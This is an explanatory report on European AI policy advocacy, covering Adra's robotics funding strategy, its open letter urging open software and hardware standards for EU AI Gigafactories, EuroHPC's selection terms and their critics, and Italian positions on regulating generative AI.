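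The authors accept that Europe can't match the United States on data, capital and computing power, or China on the cost of hardware. They want it to compete on industrial reliability instead, with robots that use less energy and computing power. They considered the generative AI of the time too unreliable to run robots by itself in settings with little margin for error, so they proposed combining it with explicit rules and predictable planning software. Newer models may have made part of that judgement outdated, as it is now over a year and a half old.

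The strategy's plan for factory data is meant to overcome companies' fear of helping their competitors. Companies would share anonymised, synthetic or non-critical data to train large general models. They would keep their valuable data private and use it to adapt smaller models to their own operations. Certified intermediaries, similar to the data companies that the Italian experts suggested in 2019, would run the exchanges.

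The requests for money are large:

| Measure | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technology flagships, for components such as safe actuators and onboard processors | €20–50 million each, €1–2 billion in all | 3 to 5 years each |
| Competitive challenges in nine areas of use | Up to €50 million each, €2.5 billion in all | 6 to 12 months each |
| Fund for 20 growing robotics companies | At least €3.5 billion | 7 years |

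Together these come to at least €7 billion, more than five times the Commission's maximum contribution to Adra's partnership, though private investors would supply part of it. Some of the strategy's arithmetic is imprecise. Its average of €25 million for each of 20 growing companies makes €500 million, and the total reaches €3.5 billion only if each company receives that sum every year.

The conflict of interest in Adra's research agenda arises here too, because the editorial team included staff from the robot makers ABB and Comau and from several research institutes that could receive the money. *Accelerating European AI, Data, and Robotics sovereignty and competitiveness* (2025), Adra's slides for a networking event, also recommends that governments favour EU-based AI in public procurement.

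Adra's most debatable position is that Europe shouldn't promote foreign robots now while it develops its own. It argues that robots, data and AI improve together, so a continent that buys its machines elsewhere will lose the base it needs to catch up. Yet Adra itself says China's industry can build robot platforms for up to two-thirds less than American or European ones cost. In the Catalyst paper, Adra also names high upfront cost as a reason small firms don't buy robots. If Europe discourages the cheaper machines, those firms may automate later, and the strategy includes no estimate of what that delay would cost.

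### The open letter on AI Gigafactories

The EU plans to support several AI Gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for training and running AI models. In March 2026 the association Adra published an open letter about them, *Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories*. Its central argument is that a site can buy chips from several makers and still depend on one of them.

The reason is the software. Developers rarely program an AI chip directly. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, and compilers, drivers and libraries turn their model into operations the chip can carry out. If those lower layers are proprietary, a model tuned for one maker's chips may run slowly on another's, or not at all.

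The dependence can deepen once the model is finished. Engineers often "quantise" it, storing its numbers at lower precision to make it faster and cheaper to run. If they do this with one supplier's tools and then run the model on that supplier's software, they have to repeat much of the work before they can move, so few users will bother to switch even though other chips are available.

Networking can also tie a site to one supplier. Large models need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and many sites connect them with a fast network technology called InfiniBand. According to Adra, one company controls InfiniBand, and a site that uses it needs matching equipment across the whole cluster. When it announced the letter, Adra (2026) said that hardware diversity is "an illusion" if the software stays proprietary.

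Adra also has a deadline in mind. It expects European chip designers to enter the market between 2028 and 2030, and fears that closed systems will shut them out of sites built before then. It asked the Commission to write these conditions into the selection process and the contracts:

- Sites must support open standards such as ONNX, a common file format for models, and SYCL, which lets programmers write one version of their code for different makers' chips.
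- The core software that makes the hardware usable must have open-source licences.
- Evaluators should reward open networking, such as the Ultra Ethernet standards, and test bids on realistic workloads.
- Bids should earn a higher "resilience" score for using several vendors, including EU suppliers.
- Contracts may not tie a site exclusively to one vendor's proprietary software.
- Operators must report each year on their dependence on particular software and vendors.

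Adra would accept sites that start with one type of hardware, as long as the Gigafactories differ from one another and each can add other chips later without a complete redesign. It doesn't ask the EU to exclude any supplier.

A system that mixes suppliers may run slower than one whose chips, network and software a single supplier has designed to work together. Adra concedes that tightly coupled hardware has "genuine performance advantages", so at that level it would require suppliers only to document how outside software connects to their chips. It wants strict rules for the tools that schedule jobs and the formats that store models, because open standards are already widely used there.

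Adra also admits that an open, mixed system takes more work to set up, but argues that the extra work is short-term and that Europe would gain lower prices through competition, safer supply and more jobs. It gives no figures for the extra work or the benefits. Its practical example is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs open-source software on what Adra calls "alternative hardware". LUMI is good evidence that a large site can do without the dominant supplier, but weaker evidence about the cost of combining several makers' chips in one place.

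Openness would also make it easier for European chip designers, software firms and cloud operators to sell to the sites, and the resilience score would reward bids that include EU suppliers. Adra represents companies in these fields. In October 2025 its news page promoted Graiphic, a company that extends ONNX, one of the standards the letter would make compulsory.

### What the Commission and EuroHPC did next

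The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU supercomputing body whose board includes the Commission and 38 states, runs the selection. It presented preliminary, non-binding terms in June in its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Bidders should expect to integrate European software that relies on open source and open standards, which is close to what Adra wanted. The hardware terms were softer. EuroHPC only "encouraged" sites to consider European products, mainly in the second phase and only where these are competitive. The ranking would also depend on the number of chips and the price per hour, which could help an established supplier if its systems deliver more computing for the money.

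The formal call for up to seven sites followed on 30 July. european.cloud (2026) reported that its criteria include measures to avoid supplier lock-in, and that bidders may reserve part of their chip purchases for European start-ups. Bidders can also buy from any like-minded country. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their hardware.

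The terms partly meet Adra's demands, but the letter may not be the reason, since other groups were lobbying at the same time. On 2 March the European AI Forum sent *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) to the Commission and EuroHPC's board on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies.

Critics doubt that the sites will make Europe much more independent. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that the chips remain American and that only about €1 billion is committed. The June terms secure the same sum in EU money, with €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. A second phase would add about €4 billion if the next EU budget allows it. States would match both amounts, bringing public money to roughly €10 billion, half of the "up to €20 billion" in Adra's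 letter.

The think tank Open Future makes a different criticism in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), describing public money as guaranteed demand for sites that follow a mainly market-driven model. Open standards wouldn't remove that worry, because a site can run open software and still rely on public customers. Adra itself calls openness necessary but not sufficient.

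There are no results to judge yet. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026, and bids for the medium sites are due by 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The sites should start work within 18 months of selection (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

### Regulation and risk

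Girardi argued in her 2023 slides that the Italian government should leave AI regulation to Europe and concentrate on developing and using AI. She called regulation important but wrote, "Non si può regolamentare in Italia" ("You can't regulate in Italy"). The 2019 expert group had taken a similar view when it advised against separate Italian rules on transparency. Italy passed its own AI law in 2025, though the government had drafted it to fit alongside the EU AI Act, the union's main law on AI.

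Eleven days after Girardi's hearing, AIxIA took a firmer public position. It joined scientists including Fosca Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi in signing the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), which asked Italy to push for binding rules on generative models in the AI Act. The signatories argued that without such rules, small European firms would be legally responsible for models they can't inspect or control. They considered voluntary codes inadequate. Girardi mentioned the same faults in her slides, but she proposed building European models as the remedy. The two positions are compatible, since both leave the rules to the EU, but she gave regulation much less weight.

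Most of the available statements on the AI Act itself come from Adra. In its 2025 slides, Adra says it supports developing technical standards under the Act. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. The robotics strategy also calls for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new robots under supervision, and warns that rigid or premature rules could stifle early experiments. Adra wants testing centres to help firms prepare for certification and to report back to regulators. It thus accepts the Act and wants compliance to be easier, which would also suit its members.

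The risks Girardi has discussed are mainly job losses, inequality, bias and false output. She is not known to have commented publicly on the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI.
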